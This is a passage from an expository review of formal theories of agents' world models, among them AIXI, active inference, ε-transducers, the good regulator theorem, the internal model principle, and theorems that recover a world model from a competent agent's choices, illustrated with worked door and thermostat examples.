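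Nothing in AIXI's formula represents a lock, though a particular program may contain something that works like one. Hutter says that any ontology, meaning any set of concepts, is implicit in the programs. AIXI cannot distinguish two environments that always produce the same observations and rewards in response to the same actions, so their relative weights never change from those set by program length.

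An error in this model is a wrong prediction, and the guarantees against such errors depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the mixture. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents typically work well only under this assumption. AIXI's mixture includes every computable environment, but it does not include AIXI itself, which isn't computable. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a weaker interpretation, in which the mixture is just an effective way to pool predictions and none of its components has to be true.

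*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that even when realizability holds, AIXI may never come to act optimally if its starting weights are badly chosen. For example, if AIXI begins almost certain that pushing a door ends all future reward, it will never push one and so never find out otherwise.

Until recently, every general agent proven optimal in this setting explicitly modelled its environment. Kim and Lee built one that doesn't, called AIQI. It predicts only how much reward each action will lead to, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. After a "locked" reading at the door, it would learn that pushing is worth 3.7 on average and fetching the key is worth 6, without predicting whether the door will open. Kim and Lee proved that its expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable. The proof assumes that AIQI's set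 of hypotheses includes the correct predictor of its own rewards, which depend on how it behaves. The result shows that an agent can do very well without an explicit world model, at least when it has unlimited experience and a single reward to maximise.

### Active inference

Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience. It calls its world model a generative model, which *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) distinguishes from the generative process, the environment itself. In the standard discrete version, both have the structure of a partially observable decision process, so the door's model is again a transition function and an observation rule. Active inference differs in how the agent updates its beliefs and where its goals are represented.

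An exact Bayesian update requires a sum over every hidden state, which is easy for one lock but hopeless for a large environment. An active inference agent instead picks the best belief *q* from a limited set, namely the one with the lowest variational free energy. In a slightly simplified version of Levine's notation, with *P* for the agent's predictions before the observation *x* arrived, this is

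$$F(q,x)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log q(z)-\log P(x,z)\right]=\mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,P(z\mid x)\right)-\log P(x).$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far *q* is from the exact Bayesian answer, and is zero only if they are the same. The other term, −log *P*(*x*), is the agent's surprise at the observation. This surprise doesn't depend on *q*, so changing *q* to lower *F* brings *q* closer to the exact answer.

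For the door, *P*(reads "locked", locked) is 0.24 and *P*(reads "locked", unlocked) is 0.14. These sum to 0.38, so the surprise is −log 0.38, or 0.97 with natural logarithms. The exact belief of 0.63 has a KL term of zero, so its free energy is also 0.97. Ignoring the reading and staying at 0.3 gives 1.19. A robot that can only hold beliefs of 10%, 50% or 90% would settle on 50%, which has the lowest free energy of the three, 1.00.

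Levine compares active inference with expected-utility maximisation, in which the agent chooses the policy π with the highest average utility *u* over possible courses of events. An active inference agent has a goal distribution *g* in place of a utility function. This distribution gives high probability to the observations the agent would like to have. The agent chooses a policy with a low expected free energy,

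$$\mathcal{F}(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(x_t)\right]-\sum_t I(z_t;x_t).$$

If utility is the sum of log *g*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) over time, minimising the first term is the same as maximising expected utility. The second term, which is not part of expected utility, is the amount of information each observation is expected to give about the hidden state, so the agent values learning for its own sake. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes the combination as Bayesian decision theory plus optimal experimental design.

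The information term can change what the robot does. With the original payoffs of 10, 6 and 0, pushing is worth 3.7 and fetching the key is worth 6. Pushing also reveals whether the door is locked, which adds 0.66 in the formula's units, while the key works either way and reveals nothing. The robot still fetches the key. If all the payoffs are divided by ten, an expected-utility maximiser makes the same choice, because only the relative sizes of its payoffs matter. The active inference robot switches to pushing, because the information is still worth 0.66, which brings pushing to about 1.03 against 0.6 for the key. If the robot has only one attempt, pushing is a mistake because it can't use what it learns. The information term is more useful in longer tasks. Levine describes it as a substitute for planning how information will help later that takes less computation.

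*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that the standard version is also limited to scoring fixed sequences of actions, not plans that depend on later observations. If the robot can take a second reading without reducing its payoff, its best plan is to take it, then push if the reading is "unlocked" and fetch the key if it is "locked". With the original payoffs, that plan is worth 6.4, but no fixed sequence is worth more than 6.

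Goals also make it harder to say what counts as an error. Levine keeps the goal distribution separate from the world model, but *pymdp* (2022) describes a software library for active inference that encodes goals inside the generative model. A high probability of getting through the door may then represent a preference rather than a forecast, so anyone checking the model's accuracy has to separate the two.

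Equivalence is stricter here than in the other frameworks, because the information term depends on the model's hidden variables. Suppose the door has a light that flashes red or green at random. One robot's model treats each flash as chance, while another's includes a hidden switch that is set at random just before each flash and determines its colour. The two models give the same probabilities for the flashes, but only the second robot gets information about a hidden state by watching them. It may therefore spend time looking at the light while the first robot ignores it.

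### The smallest model that fits an interface

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, start from what passes between an agent and the world. They define an interface as the probability of each sequence of outcomes, given each sequence of actions, where later actions can't affect earlier outcomes. A world model is then any sequence of internal states *s<sub>t</sub>* that contains everything from the past that matters for the next outcome *y<sub>t</sub>*:

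$$p(y_t\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t},y_{0:t-1})=p(y_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Later actions can't affect earlier states either. The most convenient models of this kind are transducers, machines with a memory that take in an action, produce an outcome and update the memory, all according to fixed probabilities. Every interface has at least one transducer, since a machine could remember the entire history. Computational mechanics, the field these ideas come from, studies how little memory a machine needs to model processes of all kinds.

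For the door, the smallest transducer that produces every outcome with the right probability has two memory states, locked and unlocked. But the robot can't keep this model up to date itself, because its readings don't tell it which state the transducer is in. The smallest model whose memory contains only information from the robot's own history merges all histories that lead to the same predictions. For example, the readings "locked, unlocked, locked" merge with a single "locked", because both leave the robot at 0.63. Until a push reveals whether the door is locked, the predictions depend only on how many more "locked" than "unlocked" readings there have been. That difference can be any whole number, so this model has infinitely many states.

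Rosas and colleagues call the second kind of model the ε-transducer. They proved that it is the smallest predictive model of its interface and that merging equivalent states reduces every predictive model to it. Two robots could have different theories of what is behind the door, but if both theories fit the same interface and both robots update their beliefs correctly, their beliefs reduce to the same ε-transducer. The ε-transducer merges histories whose rows in the system-dynamics matrix are identical. A predictive state representation also uses the weighted sums that relate different rows, so it describes the same door with two numbers.

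A model is harder to shrink if its memory doesn't have to come from history. Merging equivalent states can stop before reaching the smallest possible model, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding that model. A method exists if the model may use negative "probabilities". The resulting model is smaller but harder to interpret, and it can't be run as a simulation, because no state can occur with a probability of −0.2.

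This framework leaves out everything that makes no difference at the interface. If the robot lost its sensor and could only use the key, the lock would disappear from the smallest model, because the key always works. Two models are equivalent only if they generate the same interface, with exactly the same probabilities. That is stricter than Dovetail's proposal that a definition should have an error parameter. Looser merging is possible, but it distorts the interface.

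### Why the same predictions allow different hidden variables

A hidden variable affects predictions only through its effect on observations, and many different variables can have the same effect. Suppose there is no lock, and a guard behind the door holds it shut 30% of the time. The sensor detects the guard with the same 80% reliability, and the guard lets anyone with a key through. This model gives every test the same probability as the original one, so the robot cannot learn which is true from any sequence of readings, pushes and keys. A model can also replace the lock with the number of "locked" readings minus the number of "unlocked" readings, which describes the robot's evidence rather than the door, and still make all the same predictions.

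The difference matters once the robot can take a new action. A screwdriver will remove a lock but not a guard, so two models that made identical predictions until now will predict different results from using one. Equivalence is always relative to a set of actions and observations, and an agent's good predictions within that set don't establish which hidden variables it uses. Researchers developed the theory of natural latents to find conditions under which those variables must match. For some purposes, a weaker standard than equal predictions is enough, such as value equivalence, which requires only that two models predict the same reward for the relevant plans.

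| Framework | World model | Hidden state | Causation | Goals | Is the agent in its own model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially observable decision process | Transition function and observation rule | Explicit, with a belief state over it | Effects of the agent's actions | Outside the model, in a reward function | No, its actions are inputs |
| Predictive state representation | Core tests and weights for updating their probabilities | None | Effects of the agent's actions | Outside the model | No, its actions are inputs |
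| Structural causal model | An equation for each variable | Possible, as unobserved variables | Interventions on any variable, and counterfactuals | Outside, unless someone adds a utility variable | Only if someone adds a variable for its decisions |
| AIXI | Weighted mixture of all computable environments | Implicit in the programs | Effects of the agent's actions | The model predicts rewards, and the planner maximises them | No, its actions are inputs |
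| Active inference | Generative model | Explicit, with approximate beliefs | Effects of the agent's actions | A distribution over preferred observations, often inside the model | In part, since it infers its own policy |
| ε-transducer | Smallest predictive memory for an interface | Groups of histories that lead to the same predictions | Effects of the agent's actions | Outside, unless outcomes include rewards | No, any agent with the same interface has the same model |

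## Theorems about regulators and internal models

The best-known early attempt to prove that an agent needs a world model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that the brain must model its environment, but what they proved is much weaker.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns the state of a system, *S*, a regulator's response, *R*, and the outcome, *Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*), where ψ is a fixed function. Each system state has a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule *p*(*R* | *S*) that gives the probability of each response in each state, so the proof assumes that the regulator can observe the state.

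A natural test of a regulator would be whether the outcome falls in some set of good outcomes. Conant and Ashby mention this test but use a different one, the entropy of the outcome:

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z).$$

The entropy *H*(*Z*) measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. An optimal regulator minimizes *H*(*Z*). The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a deterministic function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

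The door example illustrates the proof. The door is locked with probability 0.3, but this time the robot has the key and can see whether the door is locked. Suppose the robot pushes unlocked doors, and tosses a coin to decide whether to push locked ones or use the key. The door then opens 85% of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.61 bits. When the door is locked, the coin toss can lead to two outcomes from the same state. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers entropy, so this robot can't be optimal. If it always uses the key on locked doors, the door always opens and the entropy falls to zero.

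An optimal regulator therefore never lets one state lead to two outcomes. It may still choose randomly between responses that have the same outcome, such as pushing an unlocked door and using the key on it. Replacing each random choice with a fixed one leaves the entropy unchanged and makes the rule a function of *S*, which completes the proof.

The robot that tosses a coin at unlocked doors is optimal, but its response is not a function of the state, so it is an exception to the title's "every good regulator". Conant and Ashby acknowledge such exceptions and call them unnecessarily complex. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, doubts that they are, because a regulator with no noise might be harder to build than one with some.

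The larger problem is the word "model", which here means only that *R* is a function of *S*, and that function can be constant. Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that always slopes towards the hole, wherever the hole is. Any putter angle between 60 and 120 degrees sinks the ball, so the golfer always uses 63 degrees. This is a simplest optimal regulator, and the angle is a (constant) function of the hole's location, but it contains no information about where the hole is. Likewise, the action of a robot that uses its key on every door contains no information about the door.

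In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth points out that a regulator that just outputs *S* would also count as a model of *S*, however complicated the system, because the regulator sees *S* directly. Wentworth calls the title and summary of the theorem's original paper perhaps the most misleading ever seen on a math paper.

Low entropy can also mean reliably bad outcomes. A robot that never touches the door achieves zero entropy, because the door always stays shut. Thobani mentions a possible defence, that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was keeping the outcome within narrow limits, and that those limits could then be set wherever one chose. That defence works for a thermostat with a dial but not for the door, where one of the two predictable outcomes requires no action.

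### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first replaces entropy with expected utility and lets the regulator see only some evidence *X* about the state. An optimal regulator with no unnecessary variation then bases its action only on the posterior *P*(*S* | *X*), the probability of each state given the evidence. For example, the door robot should do the same thing after "locked, unlocked" as after "unlocked, locked", since both sequences give it the same posterior, 0.3.

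Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also holds for entropy, because the best response to one observation can then depend on the responses to others. For example, if a robot reliably opens the door after one reading and reliably leaves it shut after another, the outcome is predictable for someone who knows the reading but uncertain overall. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves that the result does hold for entropy. The same post stresses that all these results are about behaviour, so a regulator may act as if it had calculated a posterior without ever doing so.

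To get a result about what is inside the regulator, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator sees *X*, stores some information *M* about it and loses the rest. Then a second input *Y* arrives and determines which game the regulator is playing, meaning what each action is worth in each state. Only then does it act. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The regulator maximises expected utility exactly.
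2. Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from *X* until it acts.
3. Storage is costly, so the regulator stores as little information as it can without losing any utility.
4. The games are varied enough. Whenever two values of *X* lead to different posteriors, at least one game has different best actions for them.

Under these conditions, the store matches the posterior exactly:

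$$M(x)=M(x')\iff P(S\mid x)=P(S\mid x').$$

If two observations lead to the same posterior, the same actions are best in every game, so storing any difference between them would waste memory. But if the posteriors differ, the best actions differ in some game, and a regulator that had stored the same thing for both observations would choose the wrong action for one of them.

Suppose the door robot takes two sensor readings and must then wait to hear how far away the key is. As before, getting through at once is worth 10 and failing is worth 0. Getting through after fetching the key is worth 6 if the key is far away and 9 if it is nearby.

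| Readings | Probability that the door is locked | Best action, key far away | Best action, key nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "locked" | 0.87 | Fetch the key | Fetch the key |
| One of each | 0.30 | Push | Fetch the key |
| Two "unlocked" | 0.03 | Push | Push |

If the key were always far away, the robot would need to remember only whether both readings were "locked", which takes 0.76 bits on average. With both games possible, it has to distinguish all three rows, which takes 1.52 bits. Remembering the readings in order would take 1.84 bits, and the extra information would never help. The smallest sufficient memory therefore has three values, one for each posterior. These values needn't be numbers and could be, for example, three coloured lights.

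The robot has stored a belief state, which isn't enough by itself to predict the effect of a push. But *S* can include facts about how the environment works, such as whether a hard push forces the lock. If the games are varied enough for those facts to matter, the robot also has to store what it has learned about them, which is information about the transition function.

One reader of Wentworth's post concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Networks do resemble the theorem's regulator, because their weights store information from training for use on later inputs. However, the theorem applies only to regulators that are exactly optimal and store the least information possible, and trained networks meet neither condition. The storage condition matters because a robot with spare memory can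 keep both readings and do just as well. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has a store of information, so it can't explain why an agent would have one.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers developed a related result in the 1970s. Suppose a car's cruise control must hold a set speed on a steady hill. If the extra throttle is proportional to the speed error, the car never reaches the set speed, because zero error would mean zero extra throttle. Engineers solve this with an integrator, a component that adds up past errors. When the error reaches zero, the integrator keeps its value and the throttle stays open. That value serves as a model of a constant disturbance. If the road rises and falls in regular waves, the controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

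Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a general version. It has a controller, a plant (the thing under control, here the car) and an exosystem, the outside source of disturbances or of the signal to follow. A fixed function α takes the state *x* of the whole system to the next state, and γ(*x*) is the controller's part of that state. Wonham makes four assumptions:

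- **Internal stability:** From any starting point, the system settles into a pattern in which the exosystem's state determines the states of the plant and the controller.
- **Perfect regulation:** The settled system stays in its target states, where the error is zero.
- **Error feedback:** In a target state, the controller's next state depends only on its current one, because there is no error to react to.
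- **Exosystem detectability:** While regulation is perfect, the full sequence of controller states is enough to work out the state of the exosystem.

It follows that in the settled pattern, the controller has a transition function α<sub>*C*</sub> of its own, with

$$\alpha_C(\gamma(x))=\gamma(\alpha(x)),$$

and that different exosystem states always go with different controller states. In other words, the controller runs a faithful copy of the exosystem.

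The copy is faithful because two different exosystem states cannot correspond to the same controller state. If they did, the controller, which runs on its own, would go through the same sequence of states in both cases. The sequence could then not distinguish them, which contradicts detectability. A reader of an explanatory post, *The Internal Model Principle*, asked whether the theorem just assumes its conclusion, and the post's author largely agreed. The theorem is interesting because of the further claim that real controllers meet its assumptions.

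Many systems don't meet the assumptions of the internal model principle. One assumption, error feedback, requires the controller to run on its own while the system is within its limits. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that this fails for a controller that has to keep a noisy system within a margin. For example, a cruise control on a gusty day has to keep correcting the speed even while it is within the limits. Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that the exosystem's state determines everything else.

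The principle doesn't require the controller to do anything, either. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025) gives the example of two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each counts as a model of the other, although smashing one would have no effect on the other. Even in a working controller, the principle guarantees only a model of the exosystem, which the controller can't affect. The cruise control must have a model of the hill, but the theorem doesn't require a model of what the throttle does.

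### A bicycle spring and a rock

Thobani argues that even a system that meets all four assumptions may have no real model. The counterexample is a bicycle with front suspension, where the ground is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Regulation is perfect when the frame stays level. In Thobani's version, each change in the height of the ground is half the previous one, until the ground levels out. Higher ground compresses the spring more, so each state of the ground corresponds to a different state of the spring, and the spring qualifies as an internal model.

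But the spring doesn't use this match to predict anything. It contains information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, and nobody could take it off the bicycle and use it to work out what the ground ahead is like.

Thobani argues that requiring the exosystem to stop affecting the controller once regulation is perfect does not fix the definition. The counterexample is a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. No later wave affects the rock in either place, but its radiation serves as a clock, and the time and the rock's location together determine the height of every later wave. If someone sorts the rock's states into two groups, one for each wave height, the rock satisfies the definition even with the added requirement. A person could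 use the rock to predict the waves, but only by supplying the rule for sorting its states.

Thobani proposes that a real model has to make predictions about its target that an agent can use to guide behaviour. That excludes the spring and the rock. The cruise control is a borderline case. It uses the integrator's value to set the throttle, and that value is right as long as the slope stays the same, but the controller never compares the results of different actions.

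Some newer work defines models even more loosely. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) treats information shared between the regulator and the system as a model, without requiring a copy. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd that links a controller's success to the information it shares with its environment. Shared information is easier to measure than whether a regulator uses that information, but counting it as a model would mean that the spring has a model of the ground, since the two share plenty of information.

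### Beliefs that an observer attributes

A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objects that a room thermostat controls the temperature "without modelling or learning anything". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator, including a thermostat, as having beliefs about its environment.

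Their agent has an internal state *x*, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. The environment has a state *y*. Time moves in steps and nothing is random. An observer chooses a good set *G* of pairs (*x*, *y*), and the agent is a good regulator if *G* contains a non-empty set *K* that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer then interprets an agent in state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of the states

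$$\psi(x)=\{\,y:(x,y)\in K\,\}.$$

Each of these beliefs is a set of possible states, without probabilities. To update consistently, the new belief after each action and reading must include every state that the old belief and the reading allow. It may include others, since the agent can forget. Virgo and colleagues proved that the agent and environment never leave *K* if and only if the beliefs update in this way. Because *K* lies inside *G*, the agent also always "believes" that its goal is met.

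Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree a minute when it is on, and the room cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees or above and on at 19 or below. Within the good set of 19 to 21 degrees, the temperature cycles through 19, 20, 21 and 20. The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. After a minute of heating from 19 or 20, the room must be at 20 or 21. A reading of 20 leaves the heater on and a reading of 21 turns it off, so in both cases the temperature fits the belief for the heater's new state.

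The theorem doesn't require the internal model principle's special assumptions or an agent that observes its whole environment. The good set can also be made up of the agent's own states, such as a healthy body temperature, so an animal that regulates only itself still counts as having a model of its surroundings. But the model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues contrast a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, with a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one belief that never changes. They don't share Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model.

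Virgo and colleagues say that a model an observer attributes to an agent belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, though the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real. For example, once the thermostat has settled into its cycle, the heater being on means that the room is below 21 degrees, and anyone could use that information. But if the observer widens the good set to 18 to 22 degrees and takes the largest possible *K*, the thermostat now "believes" that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees when the heater is on, even though nothing about the thermostat has changed.

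The observer also has to know how the environment works to find *K*. In the thermostat example, the observer knows that heating adds a degree a minute, which nobody could learn by studying the thermostat alone. This interpretation is available exactly when the agent regulates successfully, so attributing the beliefs to the agent can't explain its success or predict what it would do in a new environment.

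A model should count as the agent's own only if someone can recover the model's predictions from the agent without already knowing them. The robot with two possible games meets this condition on a small scale, because its choices in the two games narrow down the probability it assigns to the door being locked. Richens and colleagues similarly use an agent's choices to recover an entire transition function.

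## Theorems that recover a world model from a competent agent's choices

If an observer knows an agent's goal and knows that the agent is good at achieving it, each of the agent's choices is evidence about how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, used this to prove that if an agent copes with enough changes to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of that environment. They describe the result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. A year later, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent can achieve enough multi-step goals, its choices determine an approximate transition function for its environment.

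Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a world model and a policy. These theorems cover the remaining case, where an observer derives the world model from the policy and the goal. The observer needs the goal because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a model with a goal. A robot that always fetches the key may have a model in which the door is probably locked, or it may have a goal that penalises pushing the door.

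### Finding the point where an agent switches

Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Every patient has either a bacterial infection, which treatment A cures, or a viral one, which treatment B cures. The agent can't see which infection a patient has, and it scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. An observer wants to find *p*, the chance that a patient has the bacterial infection if someone gives them a catheter.

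The observer describes a simulated clinic to the agent. With probability *q*, the clinic gives the patient a catheter and leaves the infection to chance. Otherwise, it gives the patient the viral infection. Treatment A then works with probability *qp* and treatment B with probability 1 − *qp*. If *q* is close to 0, B is the better choice. As the observer raises *q*, an optimal agent switches to A at the point where the two are equally good, which is where

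$$p=\frac{1}{2q}.$$

If the agent switches at *q* = 0.625, *p* must be 0.8. The observer learns this from the agent's choices, without seeing what happened to any patient.

Now the observer repeats the procedure with a clinic that withholds catheters. Suppose the agent switches at 0.83, which means the chance of a bacterial infection without a catheter is 0.6. Forcing a catheter on patients changes their chance of bacterial infection, so catheters must be a cause of it.

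Richens and Everitt proved that an observer can do this for every variable that affects the agent's utility, directly or through other variables. If the agent is optimal, the observer recovers the exact causal graph and all its probabilities. If the agent's expected utility is up to δ below the maximum, then for small δ the errors grow in proportion to δ. For example, an agent that may lose up to 0.05 cures per patient could switch a little early or late, so a switch at 0.625 shows only that *p* is between 0.76 and 0.84. If catheters raised the chance of bacterial infection from 0.80 to 0.82, this agent's choices might not reveal the effect.

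Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose well under all these interventions, and to do so for any other objective that depends on the same variables. An agent's choices in pursuit of one objective can therefore reveal enough information to choose well for many others.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Hospital records might show that catheters and bacterial infections go together, but not whether the catheters cause the infections or doctors give catheters to infected patients. If the training data fits both explanations, no training method can guarantee an agent that does well under every intervention, because the agent's choices would reveal information that the data didn't contain. Extra assumptions about the causes, or data from the changed environments, may supply the missing information.

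### What the causal theorem assumes

One assumption is that no single decision is best in every possible environment. This excludes Thobani's golfer, who can putt at the same angle wherever the hole is. The result also holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects the variance of a patient's recovery time but not its average. An agent that cares only about the average has no reason to respond to that variable.

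The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects its utility. Image classification meets this condition, but most robotics tasks don't. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version of the theorem for agents whose actions affect their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

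The theorem's assumption that the agent is told which intervention is in force is harder to defend. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a forum post from a fellowship run by Alex Altair, objects that this is like giving the agent a sense organ outside the world. Real agents have to detect changes through sensors that are part of the same environment.

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the agent is told about each change to its environment. They argue that an agent that isn't told has a harder task, so it needs at least the same knowledge. That reasoning is sound, but it applies only to agents that do well under every intervention on every relevant variable, and under every mixture of those interventions. An agent that has to notice changes for itself will miss some of them, so it won't meet this condition and the theorem won't apply to it.

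The theorem also idealises the observer's side of the procedure by allowing unlimited questions and exact answers. Levine lists as an open problem how many questions an observer would need if each answer were a single action sampled from the agent's policy.

### Goals made of many steps

The 2025 theorem changes the agent's goal instead of the environment. It assumes a finite number of states, at least two actions, a transition function that never changes, and an agent that observes the whole state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible events such as a robot destroying itself.

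The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually, and they can also specify the agent's action. Richens and colleagues combine these into larger goals, either in sequence or as alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs, each with the right result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The goal depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

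For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)*p*\*, where *p*\* is the best possible policy's probability of success and δ is the failure rate. For example, if the best policy repairs a machine 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must repair it at least 60% of the time. The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't choose randomly.

Under these conditions, the policy determines an estimate of every transition probability. Writing *P* for the true probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) and $\hat P$ for the estimate,

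$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For *P* = 0.3 and goals up to depth 101, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is optimal and at most 0.092 if δ = 0.5. For an agent with δ = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.065 if it maintains that performance on goals up to depth 1,001. So even a poor agent must have an accurate model if its performance holds up on long enough goals.

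### Ten pushes at a sticking door

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a door that has no lock but sticks, so that each push opens it with probability 0.3. The door swings shut after each attempt. The observer, who doesn't know the 0.3, gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- push now, and then have at most *k* of the next ten pushes open the door, or
- wait now, and then have more than *k* of the next ten pushes open the door.

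The first action doesn't count as one of the ten pushes. Its only purpose is to commit the robot to one of the alternatives. Both require ten more pushes, and the robot can't influence how many of them succeed, so it should commit to whichever alternative is more likely. The binomial distribution gives the chances:

| *k* | At most *k* pushes succeed | More than *k* succeed | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
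| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Push |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Push |

An optimal robot switches from waiting to pushing at *k* = 3. The observer can estimate *P* from this switch. Waiting at *k* = 2 was right only if *P* is at least about 0.26, and pushing at *k* = 3 was right only if *P* is at most about 0.355. The simplest estimate is 3 out of 10, or 0.3. The observer needs to see only the robot's first action for each goal, so the ten pushes never have to take place.

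Each trial adds two sub-goals, one to be in the right state and take the action, and one for the result. The first action adds one more, so ten trials make a goal of depth 21 and fifty make one of depth 101. Fifty trials narrow the range for *P* to between about 0.29 and 0.31. This is much tighter than the general bound of 0.065, which also has to cover imperfect agents. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* for an optimal agent and more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*n*, for an imperfect one.

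A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the better one. It could therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4. If it switches at 3, the observer can conclude only that *P* is between about 0.20 and 0.42. More trials still help, because in most of the bets one alternative becomes much more likely than the other. With 500 pushes, the chance that more than 200 open the door is below one in 100,000, so even a robot with δ = 0.9 has to bet against it.

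The robot's choices reveal less about rare events. Suppose each push also has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, which then resets. The probability that the alarm never sounds in 50 pushes is 0.605, so an optimal robot bets on no alarms. It would make the same choices if the chance per push were anything from 0 to about 0.014, so the observer can't tell whether the robot distinguishes a 1% risk from no risk. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with imperfect performance or limited depth need not learn some low-probability transitions. Those transitions may matter most to anyone worried about accidents.

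### Agents with one-step goals

An agent that looks only one step ahead needs no such model. Richens and colleagues call such an agent myopic and define its goals as reaching one of a set of states immediately after its first action. To do this as well as possible, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If the robot pushes when told to have the door open at the next step, the observer learns that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 0.2% and 0.1%.

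An observer with a complete record of an optimal myopic agent's choices cannot exclude any value from 0 to 1 for the probability of a given transition. Richens and colleagues prove this by considering environments in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

This result depends on the goals being all or nothing. The robot at the locked door chose between a push and a detour, and the agent with two treatments makes one decision per patient. In both cases, the observer could adjust something gradually until the agent switched. For the robot, varying the cost of the detour was enough to reveal the exact probability that the door was locked from one-step choices. With all-or-nothing goals, the observer has nothing to adjust in a single step, so the 2025 proof uses repeated trials instead.

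### New goals and new environments

Richens and colleagues also conclude that coping with changes to the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose a door has a bolt and an indicator lamp that always change at the same moment. The transition function gives the probability of each combination of bolt and lamp after each action, and the robot needs nothing more to plan its own actions. But those probabilities are usually consistent with either the bolt controlling the lamp or the lamp controlling the bolt. The difference matters if somebody else switches the lamp off. A robot that can still choose well when told about this must have information about which controls which.

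### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of random behaviour between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then tried to recover the transition function from each agent's choices.

The experiment used a simpler kind of bet than the proof. At the sticking door, the observer might ask whether the robot would rather aim for ten failed pushes or *k* successful ones in a row. Ten failures have a probability of 0.028, two successes 0.09 and three successes 0.027, so the robot switches to aiming for failures at *k* = 3. From this switch, the method estimates *P* at about 0.275.

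The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities, for some of the training lengths and goal depths they tried.

| Steps of training data | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every training length and depth, the agents had the maximum failure rate of 1 on some goals. The theorem therefore gave no guarantee for these agents, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models from the better-trained ones. Richens and colleagues also measured the greatest depth at which each agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04. The error in the recovered models fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, much as the theorem predicts for agents that meet its conditions.

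The agents' design limits what the experiment can establish. According to an appendix, each agent was model-based, meaning it estimated the transition function from its training data and used that estimate to calculate which alternative was more likely. The extraction method had no access to this internal model, but every agent was built with one. This design probably also explains why deeper goals barely help in the top row of the table. After 500 steps of data, the agent's own estimates are poor, and deeper goals can only recover those poor estimates more precisely.

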